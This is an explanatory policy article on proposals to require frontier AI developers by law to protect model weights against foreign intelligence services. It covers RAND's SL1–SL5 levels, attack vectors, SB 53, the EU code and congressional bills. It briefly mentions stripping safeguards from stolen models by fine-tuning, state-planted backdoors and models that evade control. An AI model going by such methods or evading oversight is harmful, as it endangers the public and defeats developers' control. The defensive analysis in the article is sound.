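# Proposals to Require Frontier AI Developers by Law to Withstand State Attackers

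## Model weights, state attackers and security levels

A state-level security mandate is a legal duty, backed by a penalty, to protect an artificial intelligence (AI) model well enough to withstand a foreign intelligence service. Think tanks, national-security writers and safety researchers, most of them American, have proposed that governments place this duty on frontier developers, companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that train models at or near the highest current level of capability. The duty would mainly protect the model weights, a very large file of the learned numbers that make up a trained model. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the American nonprofit research organization RAND, introduced much of the debate's vocabulary. It sorts attackers into five classes and defenses into five matching Security Levels, SL1 to SL5.

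### What a thief gets

Training runs enormous amounts of text and other data through a model and adjusts its numbers, called weights, until its outputs become useful. Anyone who has the final weights and knows the architecture, the fixed plan by which the model combines them, can run the model. By 2024, a frontier model's weights took up terabytes of storage.

Model weights are expensive to produce. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. The training run is the smaller part of the total cost. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that on the final training runs of released models. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and basic research. Spending has since grown a great deal. According to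 Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. That figure covers all its computing, not only training.

A thief who copies the weights gets the product of that work without paying for it. RAND found that the thief would need only two more things to have a working model: the architecture, which the thief might infer from the structure of the weights, and computing power to run it. In 2024 RAND put the cost of that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word), so a text as long as a novel would cost under a dollar.

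The simplest use of a stolen model is to run it unobserved. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* explains that a developer that keeps its weights private and offers the model only through its own interface can update, restrict or withdraw the model and see who uses it for what. The developer can't do any of this with a copy on someone else's machines.

The thief can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests. The evidence comes from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Beyond the Binary*, a 2026 report on such models, notes that developers cannot recall them after release and that users can bypass the safeguards with further training. That takes little expertise or money, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and thousands of versions without safeguards already circulate on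 Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. A stolen model would lack the documentation and support that usually accompany a published one, but this would hardly stop a state.

Finally, the thief can train the copy further for purposes its developer never intended. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that the weights may also reveal part of how the developer made them, although a rival can steal algorithmic insights (the methods and know-how behind a model) without accessing the weights.

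RAND concentrated on weights partly because they are easier to guard than anything else of comparable value. An engineer can memorize a model's architecture but not terabytes of numbers, and most people who work with a model need its outputs, not the file itself. A leak is also permanent. RAND cited press reports of leaked models from Meta and the French company Mistral, and counted at least one of them, perhaps both, among the leading models of the day. It left open-weight models out of its framework because there is no point in guarding particular copies once a developer has published the weights.

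### RAND's attackers and levels

RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security specialists and senior security staff at frontier companies, and identified 38 attack vectors, or distinct techniques that could bring an intruder closer to the weights. They included a technique if they found evidence of its real-world use, if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts vouched for cases that were not public.

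The 38 vectors fall into nine categories. Four concern ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing credentials, breaking the access-control system, and going around it, for instance by finding a poorly protected second copy. A fifth, specific to AI, includes distillation, in which the attacker copies a model's abilities by training another model on its outputs, without stealing the weights. The other four are access to isolated networks and stray signals, physical intrusion (up to armed break-in and military takeover), tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted job candidates. Some tools are cheap; a $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Strength in one category does not make up for weakness in another, since a company with excellent software security can still unknowingly hire a spy.

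To work out which techniques a developer must worry about, RAND ranked attacks by the resources behind them, using five operational capacity classes (OC1 to OC5). It then defined each security level by the class of attack that level should stop. The figures below are RAND's from 2024, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint them in full.

| Level | Class of attack it should stop | Resources behind one operation | Typical attackers |
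|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | OC1, amateur attempts | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| SL2 | OC2, professional opportunistic efforts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hackers, or hacker groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | OC3, crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with inside access | Criminal groups, terrorist organizations, industrial spies, disgruntled staff |
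| SL4 | OC4, standard operations by leading cyber institutions | 100 people from several professions, a year, up to $10 million, with state resources | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
| SL5 | OC5, top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000 people, years, up to $1 billion, with state infrastructure built over decades | The few operations that the strongest states rank highest |

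The classes describe operations rather than countries. The most capable states can run more than 100 OC4 operations a year but only a handful at OC5. A developer at SL4 would therefore probably stop a routine attempt by a leading state's cyber unit, but could still lose its weights to the same state if its leaders made the theft a priority. "State-level security" can mean either SL4 or SL5, though SL5 is meant to withstand operations with ten times as many people and a hundred times as much money. Neither level guarantees safety. RAND says only that an SL4 system can "likely" thwart "most" standard operations, and that an SL5 system could plausibly be claimed to do the same against top-priority ones.

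The experts also estimated how likely a single operation of each class would be to succeed with each technique against an average technology company. Success means getting closer to the weights, not stealing them. For placing a trained agent among the company's job applicants, they put the chance at no more than 20 percent for the three lowest classes, between 40 and 60 percent for OC4, and above 80 percent for OC5. Eight of the 38 techniques were probably beyond the ability of every class below OC4, so a company that prepares only for criminals may never have considered them.

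RAND also drew up a benchmark for each level, listing the minimum measures needed to reach it. The upper levels differ, for example, in how they limit the data that can leave the place where the weights are stored. At SL3, staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying difficult. In one version, researchers may run any code on the server that holds the weights, but the server sends back no more than 400 kilobytes an hour. That comes to about 3.5 gigabytes a year, or roughly a third of one percent of a one-terabyte model. RAND advises a wide margin, because a thief can store each number less precisely and still have a model that works well. An attacker who takes over the software might remove such a cap, so at SL4 the limit is built into hardware, such as cables that cannot carry more, and applies to all connections combined. RAND's example is a limit of 5 percent of the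 size of the weights per year, at which a full copy would take 20 years.

At SL5 the weights sit on a network with no connection to the outside. Data leaves rarely, after several people have approved it, on storage devices that hold at most a hundredth of the full weights. Since customers cannot use a model on a sealed network, RAND proposed that developers serve them from tamperproof hardware that runs the model but cannot release its weights. RAND knew of no such device and judged SL5 as a whole impossible to achieve at the time. The benchmarks also call for two independent layers of defense at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5, each of which should hold even if all the others fail.

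RAND offered these lists as information for security teams and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A legislature that wanted to put "SL4" into a statute would therefore have to decide whether to require the level itself, which is an outcome (this class of attacker would probably fail), or the benchmark, which is a set of measures that experts expected to produce that outcome.

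### The attacker at the top of the scale

The most detailed attempt to turn SL5 into engineering requirements comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025 and brings together frontier developers, data-center operators and government specialists. Its draft, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), adopts RAND's description of the top attacker, which has the equivalent of 1,000 experts with skills years ahead of anything public, working for years on budgets of up to $1 billion, with access that their state has built up over decades. For comparison, under RAND's benchmark for SL4, a developer needs a security team of about 100.

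AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* lists social engineers, saboteurs, surveillance and logistics specialists and human intelligence agents alongside the hackers in such a force, all with legal protection at home. One team can look for software flaws that the vendor has not yet discovered while another approaches employees. RAND says recruiting employees is easier than most people assume because the recruiter need not admit to working for a foreign state. An employee who thinks AI is moving too fast might hear from someone who appears to share the worry and asks for a little help. Recruiters could also threaten an employee's relatives.

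States have already stolen well-guarded secrets of great value. The talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives the example of the F-35 fighter, whose designs China stole although the United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property alone. This is a single notorious case, but the public record probably understates the problem, since many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public.

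Thiergart and colleagues mainly consider a developer close to automating AI research, whose models could help a rival state build better ones. They therefore extend protection beyond the weights to research, software, and the data that goes into and comes out of the models. The standard's requirements apply to "covered models", which the developer itself designates. The task force does not seek to compel anyone. It wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. Without such an effort, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

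RAND's attacker budgets may also buy more now than they did in 2024. In *The AI Security Landscape*, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that AI agents can now carry out complex cybersecurity tasks on their own, and that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws. Defenders have the same tools, but a small group with a good model may now manage some of what RAND's experts thought only a larger one could do. A law that defined the attacker by headcount and budget would therefore soon be out of date.

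### Four kinds of obligation

If a foreign intelligence service copies a frontier model's weights, the kind of obligation the developer was under determines whether it has broken any rule.

A frontier AI developer may have made only a voluntary pledge about security. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023, began as pledges of this kind, stating what protections each company would adopt as its models became more capable. A company that falls short of its pledge risks embarrassment and lost business, and it can rewrite the pledge when it likes.

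A legislature can go further and require the company to publish a security plan and follow it. The International AI Safety Report 2026, as summarized in IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, notes that a few jurisdictions are starting to make some risk-management practices legal requirements. A company violates this type of rule by departing from its plan, so one that promised SL2 and delivered it has complied even if spies broke in easily.

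Under a duty of "reasonable" security, a regulator or court, rather than the company, decides what standard applies by asking what a careful developer would have done given the risks and costs. The answer depends heavily on what other developers do. If none of them has reached SL4, it is hard to call a company careless for stopping at SL3. Even a theft by a thousand-person state operation might not prove carelessness, since the attacker's skill could explain it.

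A duty to withstand a named class of attacker leaves much less room for that defense. A company whose protections would probably fail against that attacker is in breach, regardless of what its rivals do or what it promised in its own plan. Depending on how the law tests compliance, it could be in breach before anyone has stolen anything. Only this last duty is a state-level mandate, and only when the named attacker belongs to OC4 or OC5. A statute requiring SL3 would also be a security mandate, but against criminals and insiders rather than states.

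People who agree that states will try to steal frontier models still disagree about whether to require developers to withstand them, and RAND noted in 2024 that there was a lively debate over how much security different models need, if any. Some want governments to require state-level security now, before the theft of a model becomes more dangerous. Others would first develop the means to achieve it, with public help. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Sella Nevo, lead author on RAND's report, outlines a national effort to reach SL5. Another proposal is to make the duty a condition of selling to the government. Some would set no fixed level and rely on liability, insurance and disclosure to push companies toward better protection. Opponents of any mandate think it would be unachievable, slow development, favor the largest firms or move the industry toward nationalization.

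## What current laws and bills require of developers' security

California, New York and the European Union have laws that require frontier developers to address security, but none requires SL4, SL5 or the ability to withstand a foreign intelligence service. The two states require developers to publish a security plan and follow it. The EU requires an "adequate" level of protection and lets the developer make the first proposal of what that means. In Congress, the firmest security language is in a 2024 bill that would have had a federal agency write the standard but did not specify which attacker it should stop.

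### State laws

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, came closer to requiring developers to withstand state attackers than the law the state later passed. It would have required developers of the largest models to take "reasonable" cybersecurity measures appropriate to the model's risks, "including from advanced persistent threats or other sophisticated actors". An advanced persistent threat is a skilled, well-funded group that can stay inside a network for months, and many of these groups work for governments. The drafters clearly had state attackers in mind, but they asked only for reasonable measures, which is a weaker duty than having to stop such a group.

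After the veto, legislators asked less of developers. State bills moved toward transparency and away from liability, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Carnegie compared three of these bills, from California, New York and Michigan, all of which would have required major developers to publish "Safety and Security Protocols" that explained, among other things, their security measures.

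The California bill in that group, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It requires large frontier developers to write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework". Among other things, the framework must cover how the company protects unreleased model weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". That phrase covers both a disgruntled engineer and a thousand-person intelligence operation, but the statute sets no minimum level of protection against either, so each developer decides which attackers to defend against and how well.

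The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a company fails to publish a framework, departs from it, or makes materially false statements about following it. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent about that much on computing every 15 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Penalizing companies for departing from their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. A company that finds a commitment too demanding can change it if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It can also redact whatever would endanger its own cybersecurity. This is sensible, since a detailed public account of its defenses would help intruders, but it means that outsiders may learn little about the company's security measures.

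New York's RAISE Act went through a similar change. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 called for protections to reduce the risk of unauthorized access, "including by sophisticated actors". Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's model, in which developers publish a framework. The amended law takes effect in January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Over about two years, the attackers described in the leading state bills and laws changed from advanced persistent threats to sophisticated actors to any internal or external party.

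Illinois enacted its own law, the AI Safety Measures Act, in July 2026. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus, in the states and abroad, that developers should implement and publish safety frameworks. The effect of these laws depends heavily on how strictly officials read them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) argues that California's choices in implementing SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and around the world. One such choice is how vague the security part of a framework can be before the attorney general treats it as no description at all. Strict enforcement on this point would give the public better plans, but it wouldn't require any developer to plan for a state attacker.

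### The European Union

EU law regulates both developers' security and what they publish about it. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk", its category for the most capable ones, must ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act does not define "adequate". Most of the detail is in a Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing the code is voluntary. Companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show compliance some other way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, but Meta refused.

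The code's March 2025 draft used RAND's scale and set a minimum of SL3, the level meant to stop criminal groups and insiders. The final version has no numbered level. Instead, each signatory defines a "Security Goal" that specifies the attackers its defenses should stop. These must include "non-state external threats, insider threats, and other expected threat actors", and the company must take into account its models' current and expected capabilities.

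The code comes close to requiring developers to withstand insiders and outsiders who do not work for a state. The requirement is much weaker for intelligence services, because it covers them only if they count as "expected" attackers. A developer that has publicly warned of foreign espionage would have trouble explaining why its Security Goal leaves states out. But the code does not specify how strong a state operation the developer should be able to stop, and a goal that covered only OC4 would leave out the top-priority operations in OC5.

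The code lists measures for reaching the goal. Signatories keep a register of every device and location that holds the weights, encrypt the weights in storage, restrict and monitor access, limit how fast data can leave through software interfaces, check the backgrounds of staff with access, and have outsiders test the defenses. A company may replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective, and may phase the measures in as a model becomes more capable. A model is exempt if it is weaker than one that anybody can already download. Most of these measures correspond roughly to RAND's benchmarks for SL3, and none is like the sealed network of SL5.

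The European Commission's AI Office judges whether a company's protection is adequate. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with an annual turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine is $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California.

### Federal attempts before 2026

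The US government has also tried to protect weights through export controls. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or diffusion rule. It placed the weights of the most advanced closed models under export licensing for the first time and set security conditions for overseas data centers receiving advanced chips and weights under its general authorizations. Because the rule regulated exports, it did little to protect weights kept in the United States, where a foreign intelligence service could still steal them. The security conditions had no practical effect because on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

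In December 2024, Mitt Romney and four other senators from both parties introduced a much more direct bill, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616). Under it, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which leads the defense of civilian government networks, would work with the National Security Agency (NSA), the standards institute NIST and a new office in the Commerce Department to "develop or identify" standards to "safeguard artificial intelligence model weights and other sensitive information". Developers would have to implement the standards and report on how they had done so, and the new office could set up ways to check. The phrase "other sensitive information" could cover algorithmic insights, which the California law does not mention in its clause on weights.

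A developer that failed to comply would have faced a fine of up to $1 million a day. The office could have blocked a model's release only if the model posed insufficiently mitigated chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks, not for weak security alone.

S. 5616 would have imposed a binding security duty, with CISA defining the standard and a serious penalty for violations, but it did not specify how strong the security had to be. Its findings mention that terrorists or "adversarial nation state regimes" could one day exploit advanced AI, but its section on cybersecurity standards names no attacker. CISA could have written a standard equivalent to SL4, or one that any well-run bank already meets. The bill also set a one-year deadline for most of its other standards but none for this one. It lapsed when the 118th Congress ended in January 2025.

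### The FRONTIER Act

The main House effort of 2026 began in June with a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the draft with the California and New York laws and finds that it borrowed many of their definitions but changed some. Under the draft, for example, an event could count as a security incident without causing actual harm.

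In July the two sponsors and four colleagues introduced a narrower bill on frontier models, the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act* (2026), or FRONTIER Act. Its security clause resembles California's. Large developers would have to write, publish and comply with a framework that includes information on how they carry out "cybersecurity to secure nonpublic model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer". The clause names no attacker and omits California's reference to internal and external parties.

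The July bill differs from the state laws in the provisions around that clause. Within 180 days of enactment, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would issue "minimum requirements" for the frameworks, covering each subject on the list, and would review them at least once a year. The bill's effect depends on how broadly this power is read. On a broad reading, the Under Secretary could require every framework to provide for defenses that would probably stop an OC4 operation, which would amount to requiring developers by regulation to withstand state attackers. On a narrow reading, the Under Secretary could only specify what a framework must contain, such as a statement of which attackers the developer has planned for. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) supports the narrow reading by describing the rulemaking authority as "narrow", a description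 that a company challenging an SL4 rule in court would quote.

The bill also requires two kinds of outside review. Every large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has complied with its own framework. The auditor would catch a company that skipped background checks it had promised, but would have no reason to object if the company never promised any. For the very largest developers, a licensed "independent verification organization" also judges whether the framework and the company's practices are themselves adequate. The standard is that the model's expected benefits must outweigh its "catastrophic risk".

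The definition of that risk covers the "storage" of a model as well as its use, so badly guarded weights can count. But the harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps with a weapon, acts without meaningful human oversight in certain harmful ways, or evades control. An assessor would have to consider whether thieves could use a stolen model to help build a biological weapon. The definition doesn't cover a rival government secretly running the model only to speed up its own research, which many supporters of a state-level mandate consider the main danger.

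According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Trahan's revised version of the bill contains no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three major frontier bills now before Congress. Obernolte has not formally joined it. Without binding standards, the revised bill probably could not require SL4.

### Other bills in Congress

Senator Mark Warner's bill of July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, describes the state attacker better than any of the texts above. It refers to efforts by "foreign adversary countries" and the entities they control to "clandestinely, fraudulently, or otherwise maliciously" access developers' systems for illicit technology transfer. It also covers sabotage and the copying of a model's abilities through its outputs.

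However, the bill would not require developers to improve their security. A new Artificial Intelligence Risk Board would issue "recommendations" on cybersecurity and develop ways for companies to assess the risk from their own employees. CISA would encourage best practices for supply chains. The NSA would run a pilot program to share intelligence with companies that supply the government, but the bill expressly bars that program from setting standards.

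The one firm duty is to give the NSA's AI security center access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A provider in violation has a week after notice to withdraw the model and grant the access, and then faces a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model is on the market in violation. The government would use the access to test the model and give voluntary security guidance. If the NSA received a copy of the weights, a foreign intelligence service would have one more place to steal them from, although the NSA is presumably better at guarding secrets than most companies.

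Another bill, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, targets thieves. Its stated purpose is to prevent foreign adversaries from "extracting key technical features" of closed American models. Such deterrence can accompany a security mandate or serve as an alternative to one.

Hashim and colleagues call the two newest proposals the strongest and most comprehensive AI bills to date. These are Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. The MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company releases an advanced model, and would rely on independent organizations to check the model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

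Their comparison of the bills covers testing, licensing, liability and the pace of development, but mentions no requirement to protect weights. Licensing a model at release is an awkward way to protect its weights, because a spy can steal them well before the company asks to sell the model, and the company can use the model internally for months without releasing it. The SAFE AI Act's evaluators would also test models before internal use.

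The SAFE draft would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, require companies to "maintain specified levels of meaningful human oversight". The same wording applied to security would let the center require SL4, so a mandate would need little text. Most of the draft's measures would take 18 months to come into effect, so even if Congress passed the bill immediately, a standard issued under it would arrive in mid-2028 at the earliest.

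### Hazard levels and voluntary commitments

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy outline from November 2026 rather than a bill, proposes that the government sort models into hazard levels and specify safeguards for each. The precedents are the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. NIST, the national laboratories and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would have six months to draw up the scale, which would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Independent examiners inside the companies would check the safeguards, much as federal officials oversee large banks and nuclear plants.

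This scale would rank models by the harm they could do, and a regulator could easily combine it with RAND's, which ranks defenses by the attacker they could stop. For example, the regulator could require SL4 protection for a model able to give serious help with a biological weapon, and only SL2 for weaker models. Developers would then not have to pay for state-level security on every large model. Like the FRONTIER Act, though, this approach would leave a gap, because a model can be very valuable to a rival state without ranking high on a scale of weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control.

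The White House has so far preferred voluntary commitments, and in September 2026 it agreed the Accord on Super Intelligence with leading companies. The steps it has set dates for concern how companies organize their oversight. Hashim and colleagues report that frontier developers have until December 31 to hire external safety auditors, and according to Reuters, minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. Those standards may well touch on security, and an outside auditor would be useful under any future mandate. But neither step commits a company to a stated level of protection for its model weights, and the accord is no more binding than the companies' own policies.

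### The distance to a state-level mandate

No security clause in SB 53, the RAISE Act, the EU's code, S. 5616, the July version of the FRONTIER Act or Warner's bill requires SL4 or SL5.

| Text | Status in December 2026 | Security duty | Attacker named | Who sets the standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish a plan for protecting weights and follow it | Any "internal or external" party | The developer |
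| New York RAISE Act, as amended | Takes effect January 2027 | Much the same as California's | No particular class | The developer |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | In force; signing the code is voluntary | "Adequate" protection; signatories set a goal and meet it | Non-state outsiders, insiders and others the developer expects | The developer, subject to the AI Office |
| S. 5616 | Lapsed January 2025 | Implement federal standards for protecting weights | None | CISA, with the NSA, NIST and Commerce |
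| FRONTIER Act, July version | Since revised | Publish a plan that meets federal minimum requirements and follow it | None | The developer, above a minimum set by Commerce |
| Warner's bill | Proposed | None; recommendations only | Foreign adversary countries | Nobody |

The texts that identify state attackers most clearly are Warner's bill, which imposes no security duty, and SB 1047, which never became law. S. 5616 had the strongest mechanisms and lacked only an instruction that CISA's standards should stop standard operations by leading state cyber units, which Congress could add in one sentence. Congress would then have to choose between setting the required level of security in the statute, where it would be hard to weaken but also hard to update, and leaving it to an agency that might set it too low or take too long to set it.

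## The case for a legal duty to withstand state attackers

Supporters of a legal duty to withstand state attackers argue that most of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people other than its developer, so the developer spends too little on preventing theft. They add that a company that pays for much stronger security when its competitors do not will fall behind them. From these claims, they conclude that only a rule that binds every frontier developer will work. Many prominent advocates of security against state attackers make the same two claims but do not draw that conclusion, and ask for government help or voluntary adoption rather than a law.

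### Why developers would protect too little

Nevo accepts that AI companies have strong incentives to guard their intellectual property, but argues that they "experience only a fraction of the potential harm" when someone compromises a model. In his example, a foreign state plants a backdoor, a hidden means of control, for use in a future war, and the developer's profits do not suffer in peacetime. Economists call harm that falls on outsiders an externality.

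Theft by a state creates a similar gap. An intelligence service that ran a stolen model in secret would take no customers from the developer, which might never learn of the theft. A commercial rival that used the model to sell a competing service would hurt the developer far more. Developers therefore have the weakest profit motive to defend against state attackers, the group that the proposed mandate concerns. The Institute for Progress (2025), the think tank that published Nevo's essay, calls the industry's underinvestment in security against such attackers a "clear market failure".

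Nevo cites as evidence what companies had promised by 2025. Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security, which is too weak to stop even crime syndicates, for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. OpenAI committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) concludes that "Private sector incentives don't get you good enough security". The report draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists by Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government on AI risks. A former OpenAI researcher described two vulnerabilities that together would have let an intruder reach and extract some of the company's most valuable secrets, and said that managers knew of them and left them open for months. The report also quotes a former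 OpenAI researcher's guess that executives expected the government to "at most slap them on the wrist" for bad security. These accounts are anonymous and now fairly old, and the last is speculation about other people's motives, so they are weak evidence of how companies behave today.

Competition makes the problem worse. A company that invests heavily in security puts itself at a disadvantage if other market leaders do not follow, which Nevo calls a race to the bottom. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, calls this "a tragedy of the commons problem" in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines security measures that slow a company's research by 10 percent, or about five weeks a year. A company that adopted them alone might lose its lead. If every American company accepted the same delay, none would fall behind another, and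 the country would keep a research edge that it would otherwise lose to theft.

### Who asks for a law

Aschenbrenner listed the measures he considered necessary but did not draft a statute. They included data centers with no outside connection, research in rooms built for classified work, security clearances and constant testing by the NSA. He thought companies could reach this standard only with government help. He predicted that the government would eventually "demand a security crackdown" anyway, and that companies would find it much less painful to start early.

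The clearest call for binding law came from Gladstone AI a few months before RAND published its scale. *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), an action plan commissioned by the State Department, warned that American developers' most advanced models could be stolen and used against the United States. It recommended that the executive branch mandate interim safeguards within one to three years. Congress would then create an agency with the power to write rules and license AI development, backed by civil and criminal liability. That June, Gladstone AI (2024) urged Congress to explore licensing and liability.

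Harris and Harris's 2025 report outlined a government-backed project to build superintelligence (AI far more capable than people at all tasks), with public money for security. For existing companies, it recommended regular intelligence briefings and direct work with the NSA rather than a new legal duty.

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang reject the goal of withstanding state attackers. They want companies to withstand well-resourced terrorists and ideologically motivated insiders, but consider security against a superpower "implausible". They think achieving it would take years of extreme effort, drive away the many Chinese researchers at American companies and force the remaining staff to move somewhere isolated. They also believe that rival states' ability to sabotage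 each other's AI projects deters any of them from seizing dominance, so heavy fortification could provoke an attack. They want governments to mandate penetration testing, in which hired hackers look for weaknesses, and to share intelligence with developers.

Groups that use RAND's highest security level, SL5, tend to favor preparation over legal requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Setting the Foundation of a New National Strategy on AI* (2025) called defense against state attacks a national security priority. The institute also leads the SL5 Task Force, which does not seek to compel anyone. Nevo would have the government pay for the tools first. Companies could later adopt them voluntarily, in response to incentives, or because the law required it.

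Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants a binding law. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) points out that a company could satisfy the California law by stating that it did "essentially nothing" about a risk it thought unimportant. In September 2026, ARI (2026) and 19 other organizations asked the Senate to let the government set "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards". Their letter does not mention a security level or a foreign intelligence service, so Congress could grant the request without requiring any particular protection for model weights.

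| Call | Attacker to withstand | Route |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | China at full effort | Crash program with government help |
| Harris and colleagues, 2024 | Thieves who would use US models against the country | Executive action, then a licensing statute |
| Harris and Harris, 2025 | China and other states | Government-backed project |
| *Superintelligence Strategy*, 2025 | Terrorists and insiders, but not superpowers | Mandatory testing and shared intelligence |
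| Nevo, 2025 | The most capable states (SL5) | Public research; a requirement is one later option |
| IST, 2025 | The most capable states (SL5) | Preparation by industry with government support |
| ARI and others, 2026 | None named | Statute |

None of these calls is for a statute requiring SL4 or SL5. The coalition that most clearly wants a law does not describe the state attacker. The most detailed descriptions come mostly from people who want something other than a law.

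### How well the argument holds

The externality is a good reason for governments to intervene, but it does not show that they should impose a security standard. They could also close the gap by paying for the extra protection or by making developers liable for the harm a stolen model does. The size of the gap depends on how much a stolen model would help a rival state.

The argument from competition is convincing only for the highest security levels, since companies can evidently afford good security against ordinary attackers. Anthropic voluntarily introduced stronger protections, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), in May 2025 and later described their cost as reasonable. ASL-3 protections do not have to stop sophisticated insiders or employees whom a state has recruited. Aschenbrenner himself observes that quantitative trading firms, in a very competitive business, keep secrets that an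 employee could give away in an hour's conversation.

State-level security would probably cost far more. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, predicts that it would slow research a lot, including safety research. A larger slowdown would make any company less likely to act alone, but it would also weaken the case for requiring all of them to act. American law would not slow Chinese developers, so the case depends on whether security would protect more of the American lead than the slowdown would lose.

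Aschenbrenner answers that research at 90 percent of full speed, with its results kept secret, is better than research at full speed whose results China steals at once. He is comparing total theft with perfect protection. Suppose instead that a rival would steal half of what American companies discover, and that strict security would cut this to a quarter. If that security slowed research by 10 percent, the amount that stayed secret would still rise, from 50 to about 68 percent of the companies' original output. If it slowed research by more than a third, less would stay secret than without the strict security.

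The last step, from these two claims to a legal duty, is the weakest. A subsidy would also keep careful companies from falling behind, since they would no longer bear the cost alone. A law also cannot make companies do what they are unable to do. A security expert whom Aschenbrenner consulted thought that even after a crash program by private industry, China could probably still steal the weights if this were its top priority. If so, a duty to reach SL5 without government help would fail. A duty to reach SL4, or to reach SL5 with government help, is easier to defend.

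### Anthropic's SL4 recommendation

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy provides the best evidence on whether a company will take on state-level security on its own. Earlier versions implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not put the promised safeguards in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the next security standard in those versions corresponded to RAND's SL4. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, moved SL4 from the company's own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

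Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect in July, recommends security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" at two thresholds. A model reaches the first if it could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with effects at least as bad as those of COVID-19. It reaches the second if it could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up. At the first threshold, Anthropic itself promises only to maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3. At the second, it promises to complete "moonshot" research projects on security, but not to reach SL4.

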